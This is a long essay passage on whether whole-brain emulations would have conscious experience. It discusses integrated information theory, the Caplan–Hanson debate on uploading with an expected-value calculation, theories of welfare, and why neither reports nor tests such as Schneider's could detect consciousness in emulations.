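Tononi and Koch point out that any network with feedback has a one-way counterpart, usually much larger, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps. A one-way network has a φ of 0, so under the theory, one that matched a human brain would behave just like a person but have no experience.

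In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into the best-known objection to IIT, the unfolding argument, named for unfolding a network's loops into a one-way chain. Suppose volunteers report seeing a face exactly when IIT implies they should. Unfolded versions of the volunteers would give the same reports with a φ of 0. If those reports are good evidence of experience, IIT is false, and if they aren't, it is hard to see how the original volunteers' reports could support it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or unscientific.

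Tononi and Koch propose testing the theory first on healthy people, whose reports we have good reason to trust. Researchers can check whether integration falls during dreamless sleep and anaesthesia and rises again in dreams. If the theory keeps succeeding, they can extend it to unresponsive patients, animals and machines. Albantakis agrees that theories of consciousness can be validated only in people who can report their experiences. Nobody has an unfolded brain, so this approach suggests that the possibility of one need not stop scientists from learning about real brains.

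This is a good defence of research on IIT, but it does little to support the theory's claims about emulations. IIT and functionalism could both fit every report from every living person and still make different predictions about uploads. The unfolding argument does not support functionalism either, because an unfolded person's reports could not prove that they felt anything.

Cerullo illustrates the problem with a deliberately trivial rival to IIT, on which consciousness is information travelling in loops. Like IIT, this theory implies that the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness and that cutting the connections between the brain's two halves produces two minds. So these facts do not favour IIT over every theory that gives feedback an important role. Some of those theories might count the loops in an emulation's software, in which case the emulation could be conscious.

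Albantakis mentions more distinctive predictions of IIT: a silent neuron can contribute to experience as long as it could still fire and affect others, but it stops contributing if someone disables it. Researchers are now testing these predictions. Confirming them would count against theories on which only active neurons matter, but not against every form of functionalism, because functionalists can also hold that experience depends partly on what a system would have done, as the recording devices example showed.

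### Where the theory stands

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a theory of consciousness should agree with common sense in clear cases, such as that people are conscious and rocks are not. One of his counterexamples is a simple grid of logic gates. Cerullo explains that a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain without doing any complex information processing. Tononi accepts this and replies that a fundamental theory can overrule intuition.

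If a server happened to contain such a grid, IIT would imply that it had rich experience, unrelated to the emulation the server was running. This is a serious objection to the theory. But common sense is a poor guide to emulations themselves, which are unlike anything we have encountered.

The largest experimental test of IIT appeared in Nature in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of IIT and of its rival, global neuronal workspace theory, agreed on the predictions in advance. According to the rival theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex plays a central part in this. The researchers showed 256 people pictures for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

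IIT correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last about as long as the picture did, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony it predicted between areas there. The rival theory also had mixed results. The prefrontal cortex generally did not show the predicted burst of activity when a picture disappeared.

These results tell us little about emulations, because a faithful emulation would copy both the front and the back of the brain, along with any synchrony between them. They could weaken or strengthen IIT as a whole, and therefore its claims about computers, but the experiment did not test those claims.

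In September 2023, after early results from the project attracted press coverage, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They complained that experiments had not tested the theory's central claims. Albantakis cites a continuing exchange over this in 2025, and says that some researchers distinguish "weak" from "strong" IIT. Weak IIT is the search for measurable signs of integration that accompany consciousness, and it has inspired a clinical measure described in a later section. Strong IIT is the claim that experience is identical to the causal structure of a complex, in any physical system.

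"Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for a theory whose supporters agree to risky predictions and publish the failures. But the critics are right that the evidence for weak IIT does not establish strong IIT, and only strong IIT implies that emulations would feel almost nothing.

Tononi and Koch suggest connecting a neuromorphic circuit to someone's brain to see whether the person's experience changes only when the circuit becomes part of the main complex. To learn about emulations, surgeons could then replace the circuit with an ordinary computer running an exact simulation of it. IIT implies that the person's experience would change, but the person would report no difference because the computer would send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

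## How much would be lost if the emulations felt nothing

Someone could accept everything Tononi says about computers and still not mind if everyone uploaded, but they would have to reject premise 3, that what the emulations lack matters a great deal. The economist Bryan Caplan pressed his colleague Hanson on this point in June 2016, soon after *The Age of Em* came out, and got him to give a numerical answer.

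### Caplan's three questions

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as the book describes it, and an age of em in which humans go extinct within a year. Hanson objected that his book was about facts, not values, but he answered. He took 0 to be the worst possible future and 10 the best, and read the first question as asking about a future in which ems and other AI never appear.

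| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Humans reach the age of em | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Hanson rates the second future so far above the first because a civilisation that reaches the em stage has a decent chance of continuing further. Once it gets there, biological humans add only 0.1 to his rating.

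Caplan was appalled, and replied on Econlib that human extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened" and that even an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. He was not worried that it would happen, but he thought Hanson should be, because ems live through so many generations in one calendar year. In an earlier Econlib post, he had calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything humans own, the chance over a year would be about 40 percent.

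Hanson answered in the comments that this horror makes sense only to people who think that consciousness or moral value requires atoms "whose nuclei have exactly eight protons", meaning oxygen, which makes up most of a human body's weight. He called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". He also denied being indifferent to extinction, arguing that if the future's total value is huge, a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm.

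The second reply is fair, but the first conflates two claims that Caplan keeps separate. Caplan thinks that what something is made of affects whether it has a mind. In Bet On It's *AI, Muybridge, and the Mind*, he writes that flesh at least has the potential to see, while ink and paper never will. But he does not value flesh for its own sake. In August 2016 he wrote on Econlib that, if the AIs felt nothing, preferring trillions of AIs and no humans to the present world could be "the greatest normative error ever made". He also granted that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense if ems were conscious.

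So they disagree mainly about whether ems feel anything. Caplan is nearly sure they would not, for reasons that concern how we know about other minds. Hanson says in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he calls ems "people" only to keep the book readable, not to make a philosophical claim. But it is hard to see how he could arrive at 4.9 unless he thinks ems very probably have experience, or does not much care whether they do.

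### What a little doubt does to the ratings

In his ratings, Hanson does not explicitly account for the possibility that ems feel nothing. The calculation below includes that possibility. It is this reference's own, and neither Hanson nor Caplan has endorsed it.

Let p be the probability that ems feel nothing, and treat 5 and 4.9 as the ratings for ems that do feel. Suppose that a world of unfeeling ems is worth 0 if they are alone. If biological humans live alongside them, suppose it is worth 2, which is what Hanson gives to humans without ems. The expected ratings are then

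ems with humans: 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p
ems alone: 4.9(1 − p) + 0 × p = 4.9 − 4.9p

Keeping biological humans is worth the difference, 0.1 + 1.9p.

| p | Ems with humans | Ems alone | Value of keeping humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 4.85 | 4.655 | 0.195 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.45 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A 5 percent chance that ems feel nothing almost doubles the value of keeping biological humans, and a 50 percent chance raises it to more than ten times Hanson's figure. A future with only ems is better than one without ems only if that chance is below about 59 percent. If humans stay, the em era scores at least 2, however likely it is that ems feel nothing.

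A survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives a rough idea of p. The 67 researchers and forecasters surveyed gave a median probability of 88 percent, and a mean of 81 percent, that a brain simulation could in principle have experience. The median leaves 12 percent for the view that none could, but p should be higher, since some simulations might have experience while those on ordinary servers have none. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. Even if p is only 12 percent, keeping humans is worth about 0.33.

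Reserving a small share of resources for humans might sacrifice very little. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future that gives 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them enormously, and the remaining 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants only to maximise total welfare, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it may be over 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the economy would be so large. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the digital minds matter morally, and the case for reserving a share for humans is even stronger if those minds might not.

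### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 2 for a world of humans and unfeeling ems may be too low. Caplan (2016) calls such a world "a great outcome", in which humans would be "fabulously rich and safe" while the ems felt no more pain than paper in a shredder. If the figure should be 5, keeping humans is worth 0.1 + 4.9p, where p is the probability that ems feel nothing, or 2.55 at even odds.

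The figure of 0 for unfeeling ems alone is also doubtful, but this error is probably in the opposite direction. On Hanson's scale 0 is the worst case, and a future in which nobody feels anything is surely better than one full of agony. If the unfeeling future rates 1 instead, keeping humans is worth 0.55 at even odds, and ems alone are better than a future without ems until p reaches about 74 percent.

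Suffering could also change the ratings for ems that do feel. Caplan wrote on Econlib that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". He expects most to be effectively slaves. An owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, find out how much they can do when their lives depend on it, and then threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing less. Hanson replies that threats of pain motivate people well only in routine physical work. But if Caplan is right, and a world of miserable ems and rich humans rates only 1, the expected rating of the em era with humans is 1 + p, which rises as it becomes more likely that ems feel nothing. Whether their lack of experience would be a loss therefore depends on what they would otherwise have experienced.

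The calculation also treats extinction as permanent. Peter Gerdes, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that humans could stay extinct once ems existed, because making sperm and egg cells and assembling a human genome looks easier than scanning a brain. That may be true, but somebody would have to want to bring humans back. Unfeeling ems would believe their lives were as vivid as any human's, so they would not think anything needed restoring.

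### Whether a life can go well without experience

Tubali reports in *The inner life we're trading away* that in 2026 Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author, compared a universe without consciousness to a play performed before empty benches, an image he took from the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Koch had in mind a future in which AI displaces people and automata perform astonishing feats with no one left to admire them. On his view, an uploaded society would also lack a conscious audience, although the emulations would behave as if they were one.

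The image takes for granted that a performance is worth nothing if nobody experiences it. Many philosophers agree, at least about welfare, meaning how good or bad a life is for the one who lives it. In the 1990s Peter Singer held that only a being that can feel pleasure or pain has a life that can go better or worse. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off. If either is right, nothing can benefit or harm an unfeeling emulation, and a world with only such emulations contains no welfare.

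But most theories of welfare count things other than feelings. According to one popular theory, people's lives go well if they get what they want. Others list goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. Suppose the emulated contract lawyer from Hanson's example wants to win a difficult case, works on it for months and wins. She has what she wanted, and she has achieved something hard. Neither fact obviously depends on whether winning felt like anything.

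*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) concludes that a being without experience can have welfare. The paper is about AI agents built on language models, but one of its arguments concerns a philosophical zombie with a human body and applies equally well to emulations. Suppose the zombie has satisfied desires and many achievements, but no welfare because it has no experience. If it were given a single unchanging experience, a plain white visual field, it is hard to believe that its achievements would then start to benefit it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that adding a constant mild pleasure would make no difference to the achievements either. So if the achievements benefit the zombie after the change, they presumably did before.

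Someone who thinks that welfare requires experience can accept the story and conclude that the achievements count in neither case. Perhaps winning a case is good for the lawyer only if she experiences the effort or the satisfaction, and a white field supplies neither. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recognise this position, on which each separate good requires experience, and reply that few philosophers define desire or knowledge in terms of experience. That is a reason to doubt the position, but a philosopher could define desire without mentioning experience and still think that only felt desires make a life better.

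We also risk counting too much as welfare. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if preferences are just whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behaviour, digital minds could clearly have them without being conscious. Engineers could make minds whose main wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If satisfying any preference were good for its holder, mass-producing these minds could fill the future with welfare. Mogensen (2024) remarks in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," although companies have aims too.

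To solve this, Mogensen distinguishes two kinds of wanting. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what they are most motivated to do, but they still give up something they wanted in another sense, because the thought of it pleased them. Mogensen argues that only this second kind of wanting contributes to welfare and that it involves positive emotion. He also thinks there are good reasons to believe that emotions can occur without consciousness.

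This theory excludes Samsung but may well include emulations. An emulation would copy whatever in a person's brain makes the prospect of pizza attractive, along with its effects on attention, heart rate (in a simulated body) and behaviour. If unconscious emotions are possible, an unfeeling emulation is among the things most likely to have them.

Even so, theories that count satisfied desires are less reassuring than they seem, because many of our desires are about experience. A mother wants her children to be happy, and would be horrified to learn that they only behaved as if they were. An emulated mother would want the same thing, but if none of the emulations feels anything, her children are not happy, and one of her deepest desires is frustrated without her knowing it. Lists of goods often include pleasure too, and any list that does implies that the emulations lack something important,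 whatever they achieve.

Some philosophers think a being might matter morally for reasons other than its welfare. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen suggests that autonomy might be enough. If an emulation can reflect on its goals and direct its own life, perhaps we should not interfere with it, even if nothing could be good or bad for it. However, he suspects that autonomy requires consciousness, because an autonomous being needs justified beliefs, and experience may be what justifies them. In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) goes further and takes seriously the view that moral importance rests on what a mind can do. On that view, experience might be sufficient but not necessary for a being to have some value, and might contribute fairly little to the total.

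These views would give people a reason not to delete or enslave emulations that feel nothing. They do less to show that replacing humanity with such emulations would be acceptable, because someone can have a duty to leave an existing being alone without having any reason to create more like it.

Mogensen also argues that experience is not sufficient for moral importance. He uses Lee's example of a creature fixed to the sea floor that has no thoughts or feelings, only a faint impression of brightness now and then. He doubts that it matters more than an otherwise identical creature with no experience. If he is right, the traces of experience that a server's transistors would have under integrated information theory would do almost nothing to make up for the loss of human experience.

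Caviola and Saad asked their experts how likely it is that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. Among the 50 who replied, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean about 20 percent. These figures deserve little weight, since several respondents said they had hardly thought about the question and some could not make sense of it.

The calculation can include this possibility by letting q be the probability that unfeeling ems would have lives as valuable as feeling ones. The probability that matters is then p(1 − q), the chance that ems feel nothing and that this makes their lives worthless. With p at 50 percent and q at 10 percent, keeping biological humans is worth 0.955 instead of 1.05. This reduction is probably too large, because a theory that gives unfeeling lives some value need not give them as much as ours. Someone would have to be almost certain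 either that ems feel or that feeling adds no value to bring the figure near Hanson's 0.1.

### If experience is not what it seems

Illusionists think that this discussion misdescribes what people have to lose. SelfAwarePatterns' *The benefits of functionalism for animal welfare* (2022) distinguishes strong illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, from weak illusionists, who hold that it exists but is different from how it seems. Strong illusionists accept that people are in pain when they burn their hands. They think pain consists of states that make us cry out, pull away and judge that we are undergoing something terrible, and that these states produce no further inner quality.

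If strong illusionism is true, uploading cannot take away people's phenomenal consciousness, because they never had any. A faithful emulation would have the same states of alarm and aversion as the original, and would make the same mistake of believing it was phenomenally conscious. Premise 2 would also fail, since it assumes there is a special property that the wrong substrate would lack.

We would still need some account of why torture is wrong. The philosopher François Kammerer, an illusionist, argues that we should not use phenomenal consciousness as an ethical guide. If we should care instead about what pain does in a mind, those effects occur in emulations as much as in us. But someone could instead care about the particular state of living neurons that we have been calling pain. Emulations would lack that state, so a version of the original worry would remain that doesn't depend on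 inner qualities.

Tubali reports that Koch says philosophers who call experience an illusion are "gaslighting all of us". Many people will sympathise with him, but an illusionist expects people to feel certain that their experience is real, and an emulation of Koch would be as certain of this as Twin Tononi.

In the interview, Mogensen describes a less extreme possibility. In his example, you see a blurry shape moving along a distant mountainside every morning and think "it's one of those again". The shapes have always been deer, but today's is a robot that looks the same from where you stand. There may be no answer to whether it is one of those again, because you never settled whether "those" meant deer or anything with that appearance. Our concept of "that horrible feeling" may be similar. We use it to refer to something in ourselves without knowing whether that thing is a state of neurons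 or a pattern of computation. So when a computer has the pattern without the neurons, there may be no fact about whether it has the feeling.

In that case, asking how probable it is that ems feel nothing would be a mistake, because p would not be the probability of anything. Even if people knew every detail of how ems work, they would still have to decide whether to count what happens in them as pain or joy.

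## Why neither reports nor tests would show the loss

Suppose there is a fact about whether emulations feel anything. If premise 4 is true, asking them would not help us find out.

### Why an emulation says that it feels

When a woman burns her hand on a pan and says "that hurts", nerves carry signals from her skin to her brain. Activity spreads through the areas that deal with injury, attention and memory, and the areas that control speech send commands to her tongue and lips. In a faithful emulation of her, simulated skin sends the same signals to a simulated brain, which processes them in the same way and sends the same commands to a simulated or robotic mouth. So the emulation says "that hurts" in her tone of voice and looks for a cold tap. It claims to have feelings because the engineers copied her brain, not because anyone programmed it to make that claim.

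The emulation also has her memories, because these depend on the connections between her neurons, which the scan recorded. It remembers that the cake at her last birthday was too sweet, and she did experience that taste. If a friend asks whether food tastes as good as it used to, the emulation compares its memories with the current signals from its simulated tongue. Both are states of the simulated brain, and they match as well as they would have in the original. It sincerely answers that nothing has changed. A year later it also remembers a year of uploaded meals, which it judges to be as vivid as the earlier ones. If emulations have no experience, experience played no part in these comparisons, so its absence could not have changed their results.

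### What our own reports are worth

This also raises a question about people with living brains. If the behaviour of the woman's neurons fully explains why she said "that hurts", her pain may seem to have had nothing to do with it. In that case, her words are no evidence that she was in pain, and nothing anyone has ever said about their experience is evidence that they had it.

Functionalists can reply that pain is, or always comes with, the organisation that produces the words. The emulation's words are then true for the same reason as the woman's. Believers in substrate dependence cannot say this, but they can point out that the same effect may have different causes on different occasions. If an electric motor replaced the person who rings a church bell, people in the street would hear no difference, but the ringer would still have caused the earlier rings. In the same way, the woman's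 pain may cause her words even though something painless could cause the same words in an emulation.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, similarly imagine twenty-second-century neuroscientists who can explain everything a woman says about consciousness in terms of her brain cells. This explanation need not compete with one that mentions her consciousness, because the cell processes may be what gives rise to it. But an explanation of a machine's words in terms of its internal processes might compete with one that mentions consciousness.

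IIT's supporters can give a similar answer. Tononi's group holds that only a complex can truly cause anything, so the woman's report comes from her experience. Tononi and Koch also expect evolution to have linked experience with intelligent behaviour in animals, because a brain with a limited number of neurons and connections can do more if its parts are closely integrated. In computer simulations, simple creatures evolved in mazes for 60,000 generations, and the better adapted a creature was, the more integrated its brain. Tononi and Koch therefore consider behaviour a good first guide to whether an evolved creature is conscious. An emulation would behave like an evolved brain, but it would run on circuits that engineers had designed for other purposes.

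The maze results might help explain why clever animals have experience. They don't explain why people describe their experience correctly, since a highly integrated creature could describe it wrongly or never mention it. To explain that, Tononi's group needs its claim about what can truly cause what, which is a philosophical claim that the maze results provide no support for. Most of us trust our reports because we check whether we are having experiences and find that we are, but an emulation that checked would report the same finding.

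### Why people would believe the emulations

Chalmers thinks that gradual uploading would persuade nearly everyone that the uploaded person is still conscious. Suppose a man's mother has a chip in place of a damaged part of her visual cortex. She still recognises him at the door and comments on his coat. Over the years she gets more chips, and software later replaces them. At each stage he could wonder whether she still sees anything, but nothing she does would give him a reason to, and it would be unkind to bring it up. By the time her whole brain is digital, he may have a few chips himself, and he has been treating her as conscious for a decade.

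Chalmers expects that in such a society, the idea that uploads feel nothing would seem like the idea that "people of different ethnicities or genders are zombies". This forecast is believable, but the comparison omits the physical difference that concerns doubters. People of every ethnicity and gender have brains made of the same kinds of living cell, so no serious theory of consciousness implies that only some of these groups have experience. Emulations have a different substrate, and under substrate-dependent theories that difference is decisive. People who pointed this out might still be excluded socially.

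Writing on Econlib in August 2016, Caplan says he thinks people are much too quick to infer feeling from behaviour. He starts from the problem of other minds. We observe only our own thoughts and feelings and have to infer everyone else's, which is risky because so many things express feelings they do not have. A diary may be full of grief, but nothing written in it would convince us that the book itself is sad. The same is true of films and tape recordings, and even of things that respond to us, such as video games and Choose Your Own Adventure novels. We credit a mouse with a mind but not *War and Peace*, though the novel expresses more complicated feelings than most people ever do and the mouse expresses hardly any. Caplan complains that in a world "already full of duck calls", AI enthusiasts treat anything that quacks like a duck as a duck.

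Several readers objected that no book comes close to imitating a person. One of them, Tom Davies, argued that a close imitation would have to give rich and varied responses to whatever people said to it. He also thought that emulations would be conscious because they would process information exactly as he does. The second point is the better reply to Caplan. Caplan's examples show that something can express a feeling without having it, but none of them shares the causal organisation of a brain, so they are no evidence against functionalism.

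But the diary is a better comparison than these readers allowed. Its sentences about grief exist because somebody grieved. An emulation's way of talking about grief would also come from a person who had felt it, and would survive the copying whether or not the feeling did. So Caplan is right that the talk alone doesn't prove the emulation feels anything.

### What people believe now

Surveys offer some evidence about how ready people are to believe in digital experience, although most of the questions concern AI, not emulated humans. Experts are divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Caviola and Saad cite, 36 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, the most popular view. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers collected 247 responses from attendees of two consciousness conferences in 2025. Respondents could not answer "don't know". According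 to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 6 percent thought that some already were.

Attitudes to personal survival are a poor guide to beliefs about experience. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports the PhilPapers results for a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Among philosophers, 40.1 percent considered this death and 35.2 percent survival. The duplicate would have an ordinary living brain, so those who considered it death must have been worried about something other than the loss of experience. The same paper cites a survey of cryonicists, who hope for revival after long-term preservation and are among the most likely early customers for uploading. About half felt that an emulation of them would be them in the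 ways that matter.

Many people are unsure whether machines can already feel. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 1,099 US adults in late 2024, in which 17 percent said sentient AIs already existed, 45 percent said they did not and 38 percent were not sure. In a second sample of 1,510 adults recruited through the online platform Prolific, only 11 percent said sentient AIs existed, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

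An earlier round of the same survey, reported in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), measured how much moral concern US adults felt in 2023 for eleven kinds of AI. "Exact digital copies of human brains" ranked first, with an average of 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. That average is not far above the midpoint, but the ranking suggests that emulations would start with an advantage over other machines.

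Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts to suppose that the first digital mind was an AI system built with machine learning. The experts expected about 60 percent of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years. Emulated relatives would probably convince people faster. The experts also expected only a minority of unfeeling AI systems to claim consistently that they had experience. Nearly all unfeeling emulations would claim it, for the reasons already given.

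Many people seem to infer experience from skill. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the largest survey of AI researchers on this subject, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Most of the public thought that an AI would need experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Emulations could do all of these jobs if the original people could. The list included no task that most of the AI researchers thought required experience. Both groups gave a median probability of 60 percent that we could tell if an AI system had experience, which looks too optimistic for emulations.

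### Schneider's two tests

In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider proposes two tests for experience in machines. She treats passing either test as good evidence of experience, but failing would not prove that experience was absent.

Schneider developed the AI Consciousness Test with Edwin Turner for a computer that has learned almost nothing about consciousness. Engineers keep the computer off the internet and away from anything about souls or neuroscience, then ask it about ideas such as surviving death or swapping bodies. Young children easily follow *Freaky Friday*, a film about a body swap, and she thinks this is because they know experience from the inside. A computer that grasped such ideas without coaching would presumably know experience from the inside too.

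An emulated adult could not take this test fairly, because it would remember what the original had heard about souls. Emulating a newborn and raising it without any talk of minds would avoid that problem. But the emulated child's brain would develop by the same rules as a living child's, so the emulated child would understand body swaps and pass the test if a living child with the same upbringing would, whether or not it felt anything.

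Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test has an "audience problem". The people who want a test suspect that a machine could convincingly act conscious without experiencing anything. When a machine passes, there will be some mechanical explanation of how it produced each answer, and these people can suspect that no experience was involved. Anyone who doesn't share the suspicion didn't need the test. The problem is especially bad for emulations because everyone knows in advance that the program gives its answers by following the rules of a brain that talks this way.

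Schneider designed the Chip Test with uploading in mind. Doctors temporarily suppress a small part of a patient's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function while the patient attends to their own experience. If the patient notices a loss in their experience, they say so and the doctors stop. Otherwise the doctors move on to the next part, and the technology passes if the whole brain is replaced without the patient ever noticing a loss. Because a failure might be due to bad engineering, Schneider would count only a long run of failures against silicon itself.

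Schneider wants a test because she would not trust a person with a fully silicon brain who just said that all was well. But she does trust the patients whose brains are only partly replaced. Udell and Schwitzgebel call the original person r0, the fully silicon one rn, and the patients in between r1, r2 and so on. The last few patients before rn have nearly the same brain as rn, so it is hard to see why their reports should be more trustworthy than rn's.

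The test still fails even if, as some philosophers hold, genuine introspection contains the experience it is about and so cannot be mistaken. On this view, if rn has no experience, rn is not introspecting, and some other process is producing the words. The late patients might be in the same condition, and neither they nor their doctors could tell.

Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the difficulty with a deliberately crude model of introspection. In this model, one part of the brain checks on the others by sending them a signal and reading the reply, and region B normally produces the feeling of thirst. If doctors replace region B with a chip that does the same work, the chip sends back the reply that region B would have sent. The patient then concludes, after careful attention, that she is still thirsty.

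If she said instead that her thirst had vanished, we would learn little more. Something must have caused her to say it, so the chip must have sent a different reply from the one region B would have sent, which is an ordinary engineering fault. A better chip would stop her complaining, whether or not it brought back the feeling.

Udell and Schwitzgebel see a modest use for the Chip Test among people who accept IIT. An upload made all at once might behave like the original while relying heavily on one-way processing, with little of the brain's feedback. Replacing the parts gradually might reveal this, because each new part would have to work with the feedback among its neighbours. The test could therefore be a useful check on a brain made of physical chips, but it would not expose a program on an outside computer that exchanged the right signals with the remaining neurons.

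### Measuring the response to a pulse

Doctors already need a way to detect consciousness without relying on speech, because some patients with brain damage cannot communicate. Tononi and Koch describe one promising method. A coil outside the skull sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and varies by location and over time. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or spreads uniformly.

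The perturbational complexity index quantifies this difference by measuring how far a computer can compress the recorded response. An unconscious brain's response compresses more than a conscious one's, just as a photograph of a blank wall compresses to a smaller file than one of a crowded street. By 2015, researchers had found a high index in every conscious person they tested, including patients, and a distinctly lower one in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in other states of unconsciousness.

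A technician could apply the same method inside an emulation by adding the currents that a pulse would induce in the simulated cortex and calculating the voltages at a simulated scalp. Nobody has a human emulation to try this on, but an emulation is meant to reproduce how real neurons respond, and if it does, the index will be just as high. It would fall when the emulation received a simulated anaesthetic and rise as the anaesthetic wore off.

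Emulated scientists could even repeat the original studies on emulated volunteers. They would find that the index was high when the volunteers reported experience and low when they reported none, and they could announce in good faith that they had validated a measure of consciousness for emulations. All the evidence that makes the index convincing today would reappear, even if nobody felt anything.

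A believer in IIT would say that the scientists should examine the server instead of the simulated brain. But researchers calibrated the index on humans, and nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in a rack of processors. A magnetic pulse strong enough to disturb the processors might also crash them.

### Calculating Φ

IIT's measure, Φ, applies to hardware, but Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate it precisely for a realistic system. The calculation requires a table of what follows from each possible state. Even if each of the roundworm's 300 or so neurons were an on-off switch, its nervous system would have about 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The calculation is even less feasible for a human brain, so nobody could compare a person's Φ before uploading with the server's Φ afterwards.

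If researchers found a shortcut, the result would persuade only people who already accepted IIT, and other believers in substrate dependence could dispute it. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends IIT, argues that if a silicon brain has the right causal structure, biology should not be a further requirement for consciousness. Seth would still ask whether that brain was in some relevant sense alive.

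The table sets out what a positive result in each test would show if a given theory were true.

| Positive result | Functionalism | Biological naturalism | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulation passes the AI Consciousness Test | It has experience, as its organisation already implied | It talks like the brain it copies | It talks like the brain it copies |
| A patient passes the Chip Test | The chips preserve the organisation, and experience with it | The chips send the right signals, perhaps without the feelings | The patient keeps their experience only if the chips also have the right physical feedback |
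| A simulated brain has a high complexity index | The emulation is conscious at that moment | The simulation is accurate | The simulation is accurate |
| The hardware has a high Φ | Nothing, unless the hardware also has the right organisation | Nothing, unless the hardware is alive | The hardware has rich experience, though perhaps not the one that the emulation describes |

The functionalist column is the most encouraging, but functionalists would hardly need the tests, because they could instead check that the emulation was faithful. Udell and Schwitzgebel warn that without a test that rival theorists accept, people will have to rely on particular theories of consciousness. If no theory wins general agreement, people may never settle which machines are conscious.

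### Treating feeling emulations as empty

The same lack of evidence would be a disaster for emulations that did feel. Suppose that functionalism is true and a terrified emulated worker begs her employer not to delete her. He answers, correctly, that she would say that whether or not she felt anything.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that society will have to choose how to treat advanced AI systems before it has adequate grounds for the choice. If the systems are richly conscious, he says, they deserve rights, perhaps including the right to develop in ways that go against human interests. If they have no experience at all, people may sacrifice human lives for nothing. Emulations would make this problem more acute, because they would remember being human and expect to keep the rights they had.

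Chalmers's forecast suggests that people would err toward believing that emulations are conscious. This seems right for emulated friends and relatives, but less likely for the short-lived copies in Hanson's economy. An employer who runs a thousand copies of a stranger for a day saves money by regarding them as tools. The first emulations may also be generic, as Schons expects, with no relatives to speak up for them.

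Belief would not guarantee good treatment either. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected many people to accept that digital minds existed, but they also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much welfare those minds were capable of. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents how confident they would have to be that an AI system had experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median was 67 percent for the public and 65 percent for the AI researchers. Someone who applied that standard to emulations and thought the arguments about substrates were evenly balanced would give emulations no moral consideration.

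An emulation would need electricity and working hardware to go on existing. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI systems should have rights such as maintenance and access to energy if respondents were confident that the systems had experience. Only 49 percent of the public and 35 percent of the AI researchers agreed.

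## Precautions proposed by advocates and critics of uploading

If no test can show whether emulations feel anything, people will have to decide what to do without knowing. Philosophers and engineers have proposed safeguards since at least 2004, though many were worried about other risks, such as cruelty to emulations or the death of the original person.

### Taxing minds that give up experience

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, which describes the Mindless Outsourcers, also suggests stopping them by changing what competition rewards. He would tax minds that have given up what we value and subsidise those that keep it. Suppose an emulated lawyer who does her own thinking charges $100 for a contract, and a rival who has outsourced everything charges $90. A tax of a little over $10 per contract would remove the rival's price advantage.

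The rival could move to a country without the tax and multiply there. Bostrom therefore argues that in some circumstances only a globally coordinated policy would work. Such a policy might require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government.

Tax officials would also have to know whom to tax. If functionalism is true, they would need to work out which modules end experience, which nobody knows how to do. If emulations on ordinary computers never had experience, both lawyers lack it, and the subsidy would go to the one who acts more like a person. Governments could instead tax uploading itself, or the wrong kind of hardware, but they would first have to take a particular theory of consciousness seriously.

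### Agar's wager

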